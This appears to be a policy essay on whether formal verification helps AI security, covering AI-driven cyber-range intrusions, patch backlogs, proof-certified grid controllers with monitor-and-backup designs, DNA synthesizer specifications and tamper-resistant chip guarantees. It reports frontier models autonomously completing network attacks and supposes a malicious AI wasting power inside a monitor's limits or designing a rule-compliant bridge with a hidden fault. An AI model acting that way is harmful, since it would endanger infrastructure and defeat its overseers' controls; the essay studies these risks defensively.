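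The difficulty is in the shortcuts that make the software fast. It processes requests from different users together on one chip, stores the model's working memory in scattered blocks, and reuses earlier calculations when two requests begin with the same text. A mistake in any of these could put one user's data into another's answer. A proof that the output is always correct would rule that out, but it wouldn't prevent leaks through timing. Reusing calculations saves time, so a quick reply can reveal that somebody else has sent the same text. To prevent this, the team would need either a specification that covers timing or a slower system that doesn't share calculations between users.

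## Do machine-checked outputs help defenders more than attackers?

Attackers have AI too. To prove a program safe, an AI must read code closely and search persistently using machine feedback, and both skills also help it find flaws. Hardened software therefore changes the outcome only if defenders gain more from these skills than attackers do.

Machine-checked proofs could favour defenders because an attacker needs a flaw to exploit. A proof rules out a class of flaws for every input, whereas even AI bug detectors check only a sample, as Tan notes. If engineers have proved that a parser never writes outside its own memory, and the trusted base holds, an attacker won't find that kind of error however long they search or however good their model is.

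Machine-checked outputs could favor attackers because an exploit, meaning an input or program that takes advantage of a flaw, can be checked by running it. An attacker needs only one input that causes harm, while a defender has to show that no input does. The attacker also needs no formal specification, because a computer can easily check whether an intruder has gained administrator access. An exploit is useful as soon as it works, long before defenders have finished proving the rest of their systems secure.

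Proof tools can help attackers directly. A failed proof often points to the input on which a program goes wrong, as it did for the routine that overwrote its own pseudo-random bytes. Whoever runs the tool first benefits, and anyone can run it on open-source code. The proof-only restriction wouldn't prevent this, because a checker can accept a harmful output as readily as a useful one.

### Twenty ways into a network

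Suppose a network has 20 ways in, and an attacker has a 0.2 chance of being able to exploit each one, independently of the others. The attacker fails only if all 20 attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or 1.2 percent. Now suppose the defenders prove some of the ways in completely safe:

| Ways in proved safe | Ways in left | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 98.8% |
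| 10 | 10 | 89.3% |
| 15 | 5 | 67.2% |
| 18 | 2 | 36% |
| 19 | 1 | 20% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |

The first ten proofs lower the attacker's chance of success by less than 10 percentage points, and the last two lower it by 36. That is discouraging for anyone who plans to verify a network piece by piece, especially since most organizations can't reach the last row. Some of the ways in will be stolen passwords and deceived employees, which proofs about code don't affect.

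The defenders do much better if they rearrange the network. Suppose all 20 ways in lead only to an outer area, and everything valuable sits behind a single barrier, as the flight controls did on the HACMS helicopter. The attacker has to get into the outer area and then through the barrier. Even if nothing has been proved and the barrier is no stronger than any of the 20 ways in, the attacker's chance falls to 0.988 × 0.2, or 19.8 percent. That is as good as proving 19 of the 20 ways in.

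But attackers would then concentrate on the barrier. If that raised their chance of breaking it to 60 percent, they would succeed 59 percent of the time. A proof helps most in this case, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, however hard they try. If a mistake in the specification, settings or hardware still had a 2 percent chance of letting them through the barrier, they would succeed about 2 percent of the time overall.

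The assumption of independence is unrealistic, and dropping it can help either side. If all 20 ways in depend on the same library, and that library has a 20 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the attacker starts with only a 20 percent chance of getting in. One proof that the library has no such flaw removes that chance.

Proving only some of the ways in helps defenders less when attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of all attackers have a 0.4 chance with each way in and the other half have none, so the average is still 0.2. Attackers then get into the unproved network 50 percent of the time. Closing 15 of the 20 ways in with proofs lowers this only to 46 percent, because a skilled attacker still succeeds 92 percent of the time with the other five. Attackers can also move their effort to the remaining ways in. If that raises their chance with each one to 0.5, they succeed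 97 percent of the time. Partial coverage without a barrier therefore helps least against the most capable attackers, and AI is making capable attackers more common.

### What AI systems can break into

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, measures this with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. Its results for 2026 show very fast progress:

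| Range | Model | Runs in which the model completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

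The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model had finished it before Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available at the time. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025.

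AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

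The first two ranges had no defenders or defensive software, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that the older GPT-6 Astra cost $429 per success.

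Real attacks would be harder in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models ran without their usual safeguards against misuse, nobody responded to alarms, and an important Windows protection was switched off. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against concluding that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

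A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Specialists had built the network and the NCSC had helped review its design, but the error remained. AISI found a similar fault on its own research platform when its staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations. That fault let attackers impersonate other users. Proving the router's code correct wouldn't have fixed its settings. The proof has to cover the configuration as well, as it did on the HACMS aircraft.

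These results also show why a barrier has to block every route. An attacker must complete every step in a chain, so raising the reliability of each step from 95 to 99 percent raises the success rate of a 32-step chain from 19 to 72 percent. A defender can break the chain by making one step impossible. But in Zero Energy the models worked out routes that nobody had planned, so breaking one known chain would have achieved little unless every other route needed the same step.

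### Defenders find flaws faster than they fix them

AI has also made defenders much better at finding flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview so they can search their own software before attackers have a similar model. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and criticizes Anthropic for withholding details.

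Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and by 22 May the figures for serious flaws were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 patches for 1,596 reports, including flaws of every severity.

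These were early figures, but the backlog remained in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's public records and found 26,153 findings, of which one record listed 202 as fixed and another 421, or between 0.8 and 1.6 percent. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, and the percentage is low partly because it counts findings that nobody has checked and that may be false or trivial. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. The danger is therefore smaller than the raw count suggests, but thousands of findings still haven't reached anyone who could fix them.

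Organizations that control their own code do better. Anthropic's business customers used another model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the British government has cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, and that its staff used frontier AI to find over 400 flaws, which were then patched.

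A patch protects only those who install it. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after the patch comes out, to give users time to update. Attackers can use those 45 days as well, and models like Mythos make it faster and cheaper to turn a flaw into an exploit.

Suppose a program needs ten serious patches a year and its users take 45 days to install each one. On average, they have 10 × 45 / 365, or about 1.2, known holes unpatched at any moment. If they take eight days, the average falls to about 0.2. The NCSC now recommends fixing vulnerabilities within hours, which many organizations can't do. A verified replacement for the program would take just as long to install the first time. After that, the users would need no more emergency patches for the kinds of flaw the proof rules out.

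### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, it isn't obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this for *zero days*, vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Let *N* be the number of vulnerabilities in a system, and let *A* and *D* be the numbers that the attacker and the defender have the capacity to find. If each side's discoveries are random, the attacker can expect to hold this many zero days:

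*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first factor is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds, and the rest is the share the defender missed. For a system with 100 vulnerabilities and two equally capable sides, this gives:

| Vulnerabilities each side can find | Expected zero days |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different vulnerabilities, so more effort by both helps the attacker. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many that the attacker finds few the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling* and find it in ground invasions too, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole front. But they think defending a ship with missiles probably favours the attacker more and more as both sides add missiles, because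 the defender can never fill the sky with them.

The pattern depends on defenders being able to stop an attack wherever they have found the flaw. In software, they can't do that until users install the fix. Suppose the attacker can find 50 of the 100 vulnerabilities, and the defender has found 90, but users have installed fixes for only 9 of those. The attacker can then use 50 × 91 / 100, or about 45, instead of the 5 in the original calculation. Glasswing's 26,153 findings have therefore moved open-source software a much shorter distance along the curve than you would expect from their number.

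The model also assumes that programmers add no new vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated tools would decisively favour defence in the long run if defenders could find most vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws in a component, so nobody has to find them one by one, and the class stays ruled out if engineers rerun the proof after every change. That component is then at the far end of the curve, while the unproved software around it may still be in the middle, where attackers do best.

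AI may also lead both sides to find the same vulnerabilities, which favours the defender in this model. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, a small sign of such overlap. But overlap helps defenders only after users install the patch. Until then, it means attackers are more likely to know about the flaw too.

All this supports a form of *defensive acceleration*, the policy of deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people more than they threaten them. A verified parser fits this description unusually well because nobody can use it to break into someone else's computer, but the AI that wrote it has skills that attackers can use too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* distinguishes two bets for funders. The first is a risky attempt to greatly improve AI's ability to verify software, and the second, safer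 bet is to verify small, widely used programs with tools that exist or are emerging. The second fits defensive acceleration better because most of the money buys protection. The first could eventually produce far more protection, but it might also make attackers more capable in the meantime.

### Who gets protected first

Large companies got access to these tools first. The founding partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Starting with companies whose software is widely used makes sense, and some of the benefit reaches small organizations automatically.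 For example, a dentist's office that rents computers from Amazon can get a verified isolation layer without any expertise in verification.

A small water company with its own equipment gets much less. Gekker and colleagues list staffing and cost among the barriers that can stop organizations from using existing fixes. Cheap AI also makes small targets more attractive. An attack for money is worthwhile if the chance of success times the expected payoff exceeds the cost. If a human specialist needs 20 hours at $100 an hour and has a 20 percent chance of success, the payoff must exceed $10,000. At $168 for an AI run with the same chance, the threshold falls to $840. The hourly wage and the chance of success are assumptions, and the $168 covers only the model's own charges, but cheaper attacks clearly lower the threshold.

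A proved barrier that cut the chance of success to 1 percent would raise the threshold to $16,800. Ordinary criminals would then look elsewhere, which protects the barrier's owner but may move the attacks to a neighbour without one. A state that wants a particular target won't be deterred by a poor return.

States have mixed interests in making software secure. Many are believed to stockpile zero days, and Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Stuxnet, an American and Israeli attack that used four Windows zero days against an Iranian nuclear facility. A government with a stockpile loses part of it whenever someone proves a widely used component secure, so it has a reason to harden its own systems but not anyone else's.

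A government could also use proofs to make its attack tools more dependable. A tool that crashes may reveal the operation, and one that spreads beyond its target can cause a diplomatic crisis. A proof that a tool stays inactive on all but certain machines would reduce the second risk and might make leaders more willing to use it. The specification would probably be easier to write than one for the defence of a whole network, because the government designs the tool itself. States don't publish such work, so this is a guess based on their incentives.

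### The interval before hardening is finished

Anthropic acknowledges that there are new risks while AI finds vulnerabilities quickly and people patch them slowly. Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start, which will end when attackers can get comparable models. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, matter most because users can remove their safeguards. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks. A later AISI comparison found a narrower gap, but it covered progress only up to February 2026 and may not hold for the jumps since then. AISI says open-weight models comparable to Astra may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

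Some attackers already use AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

If defenders have an eight-month head start and need two years to harden the most important systems, attackers have 16 months before that work is finished. Teams that begin proofs now will mostly finish them during or after that period. In the meantime, it is more useful to follow the NCSC's advice to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there and disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. Disconnecting a system requires no proof and makes the system harder to attack, and an organization can do it this week. Existing verified components, such as seL4 and Amazon's isolation engine, can also help in time where operators can install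 them.

Shortening the interval matters even if defenders eventually have the advantage. An intruder who gets in before a company installs its verified firewall may still be there afterwards. The proof would show that the firewall blocks forbidden traffic from outside, but the company would still have to find and remove the intruder.

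## Can proofs make AI control of physical systems worth having?

A verified firewall can keep intruders away from a power grid's controls. Dalrymple's more ambitious original plan for ARIA was for AI to help run the grid, with a proof that it couldn't push the grid outside safe limits. The certified output would be a *control policy*, a rule that chooses the next action based on the system's current state. The proof relies on a world model, so its guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

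### How engineers certify a controller

Take a toy model of a power line. Let *x* be how far the voltage is from its target, and suppose that equipment breaks if *x* goes above 1 or below −1. Left alone, any deviation grows by 20 percent each second. Outside events, such as a factory starting up, add a disturbance *w* of at most 0.1 in either direction, and a controller can add a correction *u*. One second later the deviation is

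*x*′ = 1.2*x* + *u* + *w*

A simple controller always applies *u* = −0.4*x*, which leaves

*x*′ = 0.8*x* + *w*

Engineers can prove that this is safe by finding a set of safe states that the system can't leave, such as |*x*| ≤ 0.5, without simulating every possible future. From the edge of this set, the worst disturbance takes the system to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is still in the set. A system that starts in the set therefore stays there and never reaches 1.

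Engineers call such a set *forward-invariant*. A *barrier certificate* proves the same thing with a function that is zero or negative wherever the system may start, positive in every forbidden state, and unable to go from zero or negative to positive as the system runs. Here the function |*x*| − 0.5 works.

A *Lyapunov function* measures a system's distance from its target and shrinks at every step, which shows that the system settles down. In the example, |*x*| shrinks by a fifth each second when there are no disturbances. With disturbances, it still shrinks whenever it is above 0.5, so a voltage knocked to 0.9 drifts back.

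Checking these certificates takes a line of arithmetic, but finding one is much harder for a real grid, with thousands of variables and perhaps a neural network as the controller. Ammann thinks an ordinary proof may be infeasible in such cases and suggests training another neural network to serve as the certificate.

Regulators may also be given a finished controller that they can't retrain. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) argues that authorities won't dare to approve an AI controller that nobody can explain or verify, and looks for forward-invariant sets for the controller as delivered.

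### A monitor and a backup

Engineers can also avoid proving anything about the AI. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) briefly describes a *Simplex architecture*, in which a verified baseline controller overrides a more advanced one when safety is at risk. On the power line, the AI could propose any correction. A small monitor would accept it only if |1.2*x* + *u*| was at most 0.4, because a disturbance of 0.1 then couldn't push the deviation past 0.5. Otherwise, the monitor would switch to the simple controller.

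Suppose *x* is 0.4. If the AI proposes a correction of −0.1, the deviation before any disturbance would be 0.38, so the monitor accepts it. If the AI proposes no correction, the deviation would be 0.48, so the monitor applies the backup correction of −0.16, which reduces the deviation to 0.32. Even a malicious AI couldn't push the system out of the safe set, though it could still waste a lot of electricity within it.

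Dalrymple's 2024 thesis includes a backup controller that performs worse than the main one but is safe in a wider range of situations. Ammann's version would certify the main controller, monitor and backup as one system.

### When the disturbance is larger than the proof assumed

Suppose thousands of electric cars start charging at once, and the disturbance rises to 0.3 and stays there. With the backup in charge and *x* starting at 0.5, the deviation rises to 0.7, 0.86, 0.99 and 1.09. The equipment breaks in the fourth second, and the deviation keeps climbing towards 1.5, where it levels off because 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5. The proof is still valid, but it only covers disturbances of at most 0.1.

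Engineers could assume larger disturbances from the start. The same controller provably keeps the deviation within the limit of 1 for disturbances up to 0.2. For disturbances up to 0.3, they would need a stronger controller, such as *u* = −0.6*x*, which keeps the deviation within 0.75. But stronger corrections require more batteries or power stations on standby, which the AI was meant to save money on.

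Monitoring the real system helps if things go wrong gradually. After the first second, operators would see a deviation of 0.7 where the model allows at most 0.5. They would then have a few seconds to take drastic action, such as disconnecting customers. But a single disturbance of 0.7 would take the deviation from 0.5 to 1.1 before they had time to act.

Engineers can estimate the largest disturbance from years of measurements. Those measurements are a poor guide if an attacker takes over car chargers and switches them all on together, because the attacker chooses the disturbance. The University of York points out in a post on autonomous systems that it is still hard to know whether a world model is adequate for a safety claim.

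### How much of the world can anyone describe?

Andrew Dickson thinks the gap between models and the world rules out strong near-term guarantees against the most serious AI threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, calls his essay one of the two most substantive critiques.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent.

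Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. For instance, makers of self-driving cars formally verify parts of their systems but don't guarantee that the cars won't crash.

He argues that even with complete rules, the systems that matter most would be too complicated to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, about the limit of what anyone could do, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

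Modellers also need data about a system's starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping one whole brain at a single moment would take 1.4 million petabytes. Modellers studying whether a chatbot might spread misinformation wouldn't know whose brains to include, since anyone might repost its answer.

Steve Omohundro replied that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable, instead of having to verify whatever system they find. Programmers can write particular programs with a proof in mind, even though no procedure can decide whether every possible program is correct. Omohundro thinks the same approach can work for physical engineering, where each discipline already has formal models and design rules. A proof could show that a bridge follows the rules, and anyone could check the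 proof without trusting the engineer.

Another participant in the discussion objected that the rules for bridges work because engineers want bridges to stand. An AI that wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that followed every rule but had a fault the rules don't cover. This is a serious problem for the proof-only restriction, which is supposed to work even for an AI with bad motives. The problem matters less if the AI only chooses settings, within a few simple limits, for a system that people designed.

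Omohundro's reply is convincing for systems that people build and can simplify. Nobody can redesign the human body or the public to make proofs easier, so his reply doesn't answer Dickson's objections about biological threats or misinformation.

But Dickson is too quick to dismiss guarantees that fall short of certainty. He thinks a bound of even 1 percent on the chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less interesting than a guarantee that it can't happen. That may be right for pathogens, but other industries routinely accept small, quantified risks. For example, nuclear safety standards often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year (Dalrymple 2025, *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*).

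Such a figure has to include the chance that the model is wrong. If a dangerous disturbance exceeds the assumed limit once in a hundred years, the power line misses that standard by a factor of 100, even if the proof is correct.

### The DNA synthesizer

DNA synthesizers, machines that make DNA to order, show how much depends on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to build one that provably can't make certain pathogens. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, takes the proposal to mean that the machine must verify that its DNA is safe for humans. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that biologists haven't identified about 40 percent of the RNA in the human body, and that the proof would require quantum chemistry.

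Hatfield-Dodds is right about the specification he attacks, but there are easier ones:

| What the machine must guarantee | What the proof has to cover |
|---|---|
| Its DNA will never harm anyone | Biology, human bodies and whatever the buyer does next |
| It never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens | The machine and its comparison with the list |
| It makes only sequences that an authorized body has digitally signed | The machine and its check of the signature |

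Omohundro defends the last of these. A committee or a government database would decide which sequences are safe, so the proof would not require a model of the human body. It would only have to show that the machine refuses every other sequence.

It also leaves the biological problem unsolved, because the committee might approve a new sequence that nobody recognizes as dangerous. A list of known pathogens would miss such a sequence too. The proof covers only machines built this way, so it wouldn't affect the uncontrolled synthesizers that, according to Omohundro, many suppliers already sell for a few thousand dollars.

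Dalrymple and colleagues want more than a signature check. Dickson describes their proposal as requiring a proof that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound. Someone would still have to model how a sequence causes harm, so Dickson's objection applies fully to this proposal.

Formal methods can already help with the easier specifications. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, 2026) describes two fundamental weaknesses that a formal analysis found in a leading protocol for screening DNA orders against known hazards.

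### Which systems suit a proof

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives criteria for choosing applications. Scientists should broadly agree on how the system works and be able to measure it in enough detail, and small errors in the starting data shouldn't cause large errors in the predictions. Ideally, the only difficulty is that the system has many parts.

| System | What a proof could cover | What it would leave open |
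|---|---|---|
| Batteries and voltage on a grid | Electrical limits, for disturbances up to a stated size | Larger disturbances, including deliberate ones |
| A medicine supply chain | Stocks last if demand and delays stay within stated bounds | Panic buying or a closed border |
| The design of a clinical trial | The chance of approving a useless drug, under stated statistical assumptions | Whether the drug works, and whether the assumptions hold |
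| A self-driving car | A safe distance, if other drivers brake and steer within stated limits | Pedestrians, and objects that the sensors miss |
| A DNA synthesizer | Refusal of unsigned orders | Whether a signed order is harmless |
| A chatbot that talks to the public | Simple rules about the form of its output | What people do with its answers |

Grids fit the criteria best. Epidemics, which Dalrymple also lists, fit badly because people change their behaviour when they hear about an outbreak.

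Supply chains suit proof-based AI control except in a crisis. Dalrymple suggests that certified AI could manage them with "guaranteed near-optimal performance even under extreme stress", such as the shortages during COVID-19. But he also writes that the guarantee holds only while conditions match the mathematical model, and they are least likely to match under extreme stress.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model only replaces one problem with another, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. That is true, but the second problem can be easier. An engineer can check a claim about the largest voltage disturbance against measurements, which is much simpler than working out everything a neural network might do.

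### What certified control might earn

Dalrymple's strongest economic example is the British grid, where balancing supply and demand costs over £3 billion a year. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep fossil-fuel plants running in reserve even when there is plenty of renewable power. A controller with proven limits might let them run the grid with smaller margins. Saving a tenth of the cost would be worth about £300 million a year.

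ARIA's two theses forecast much the same value from full deployment, though one gives a total and the other an annual figure. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds over many years, a figure that ARIA (2025) repeated in a call for proposals. Ammann's 2026 thesis gives hundreds of millions of pounds a year. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, £300 million a year for 20 years is worth about £4.3 billion today. Dalrymple also used "hundreds of millions of pounds per year" as a criterion for choosing applications.

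Dalrymple planned to test a certified controller in simulation, where it would have to outperform uncertified ones, and then have an organization use one in its real operations. ARIA wrote that the programme's success would depend on showing that the approach "actually works in a safety-critical domain". The pilot projects have produced research and preparation, with no reported deployment:

- **Supply chains.** A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process. It is now working with industrial partners, according to ARIA.
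- **Power grids.** PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project developed a way to coordinate large numbers of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. It also explored how AI data centres could steady the grid by limiting the power their chips use.
- **Medicine.** ARIA funded researchers at AstraZeneca to simulate drug manufacturing, and others at Lindus Health to improve the design of clinical trials. Dalrymple wrote in 2025 that "significant work remains" before critical infrastructure could use the approach.

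Work outside ARIA also doesn't settle the economic case. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) combines a learned controller with a mechanism that uses the physics of the equipment to keep every action within the equipment's limits. The paper reports that this system beats other learning methods and is "highly competitive" with an established optimization method. An operator has little reason to replace a familiar method with an AI that performs about as well, unless the AI is faster or can handle larger networks.

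Savings of £300 million a year are about 0.01 percent of Britain's economic output of roughly £3 trillion. To persuade rivals to wait, Dalrymple wanted certified systems to deliver more than 5 percent of what unconstrained AI could. If unconstrained AI added 1 percent to British output, the target would be £1.5 billion a year, or five applications the size of the grid example. If it added 10 percent, the target would be fifty such applications. In industries where a regulator has to approve each application, five could conceivably be fully deployed within a decade, but not fifty.

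The pilots were also supposed to make people more optimistic about the safe route. In Dalrymple's model of the race, people currently expect that route to take 30 years and yield 3 percent of unconstrained AI's value. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent. Interviews and simulations are unlikely to persuade a government that thinks its rival is about to build something far more powerful.

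Certified control could still make society more resilient. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 caused at least eight deaths and billions of euros of damage, and a controller that prevented one such event might save many times the cost of the whole ARIA programme. But preventing occasional blackouts would barely change the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a grid that depends on an AI controller gives attackers another target.

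ARIA has since dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end. The demonstrations were meant to show a much safer way to provide powerful AI than open access through a chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous models openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. Even if a power company uses only certified controllers, someone else can still use an unrestricted model.

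## Could certified hardware let rivals check each other's AI work?

Governments could deal with unrestricted models by agreeing to limit what anyone trains, although ARIA no longer counts on reaching such an agreement early. One obstacle is that neither the United States nor China could tell whether the other was complying. If certified outputs removed that obstacle, the modest engineering behind them could matter more than any savings on the power grid.

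### The assurance problem

An *assurance problem* is another name for the stag hunt described earlier. Each side would hold back if it knew the other was holding back too, so better information can help, which it can't in a prisoner's dilemma.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Each values the agreement at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. An unrestricted race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a bloc that secretly cheats first has a 60 percent chance of winning the race that follows, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.81, which is less than the agreement's value of 1. The table adds the case in which both cheat at once and have even chances of winning.

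| Chance that the first to cheat wins | Own choice | Value if the other bloc complies | Value if the other bloc cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Comply | 1 | 0.54 |
| 60% | Cheat | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 90% | Comply | 1 | 0.14 |
| 90% | Cheat | 1.22 | 0.68 |

At 60 percent, each bloc does best by matching the other's choice, which makes this an assurance problem. Above the break-even point of 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 percent, each bloc does best by cheating whatever the other does, so at 90 percent they face a prisoner's dilemma. A cheating bloc's lead depends on how long it goes unnoticed, so faster detection can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. Aarne and Petrie find it plausible that monitoring hardware could detect cheating fast enough to do this.

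Their result depends heavily on how much the blocs value winning. If winning is worth 2, the break-even point falls to 56 percent. If it is worth 3, even a race with equal chances is worth 1.35, and the agreement fails however fast detection is. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise, and they note that a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value winning at between 2 and 10.

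A bloc that is ahead is also harder to bring into an agreement. If it had an 80 percent chance of winning, it would value the race at 1.08 and refuse to sign unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent or its rival offered concessions. Checking each other's work therefore helps only governments that already consider the race dangerous.

### How the device would work

AI is unusually hard to inspect because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones. Inspectors could read the developer's code and records instead, but that would reveal to a rival the secrets it most wants.

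Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose to do the inspecting inside the chip's casing. Dalrymple had the original idea and ARIA commissioned the study. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, would work as follows:

1. Manufacturers seal an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-resistant enclosure, together with a small *guarantee processor*.
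2. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and it signs its reports with a secret key.
3. During training, it records facts about the work, such as the number of arithmetic operations. The processors in thousands of devices combine their records into one claim, for instance that a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations. The rival government sees this claim but not the model or the exact number.
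4. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the key, so the device can't sign false claims. It can also blow microscopic fuses that disable the chip for good. Nobody can trigger this circuit remotely.
5. As an option, the guarantee processor's *firmware*, its built-in software, enforces rules as well. It might halt a large training run unless the developer tests the model in an agreed way.
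6. The governments that set the rules sign each firmware update. An update expires after, say, three months, and a device without a current one stops working.

An agreement could use the first four steps alone. The blocs would then learn quickly of any cheating, but they would also keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could use to race each other the day the agreement collapsed. Enforced rules prevent that but also raise the reward for finding a way around them, because the rival's chips stay locked.

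### What a proof adds

Aarne and Petrie can't rule out a firmware flaw that would let one side take over huge numbers of devices very quickly. Physical tampering is slower because someone has to open the devices one at a time. The best argument for using formal verification here is that a proof about the firmware can rule out attacks that spread to every device at once, leaving only attacks that require work on each chip.

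Proofs are also useful between people who distrust each other. American engineers could have an AI write the firmware and prove it correct, and Chinese engineers could check the proof on their own computers with a checker they wrote themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open projects such as the verified seL4 kernel and OpenTitan, a security chip design.

Both sides would still have to agree on the specification, and a saboteur could hide a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that America's National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. A program proved to follow such a standard exactly would contain the weakness too. Aarne and Petrie recommend that designers from both sides justify every choice to each other, which takes much longer than running a checker.

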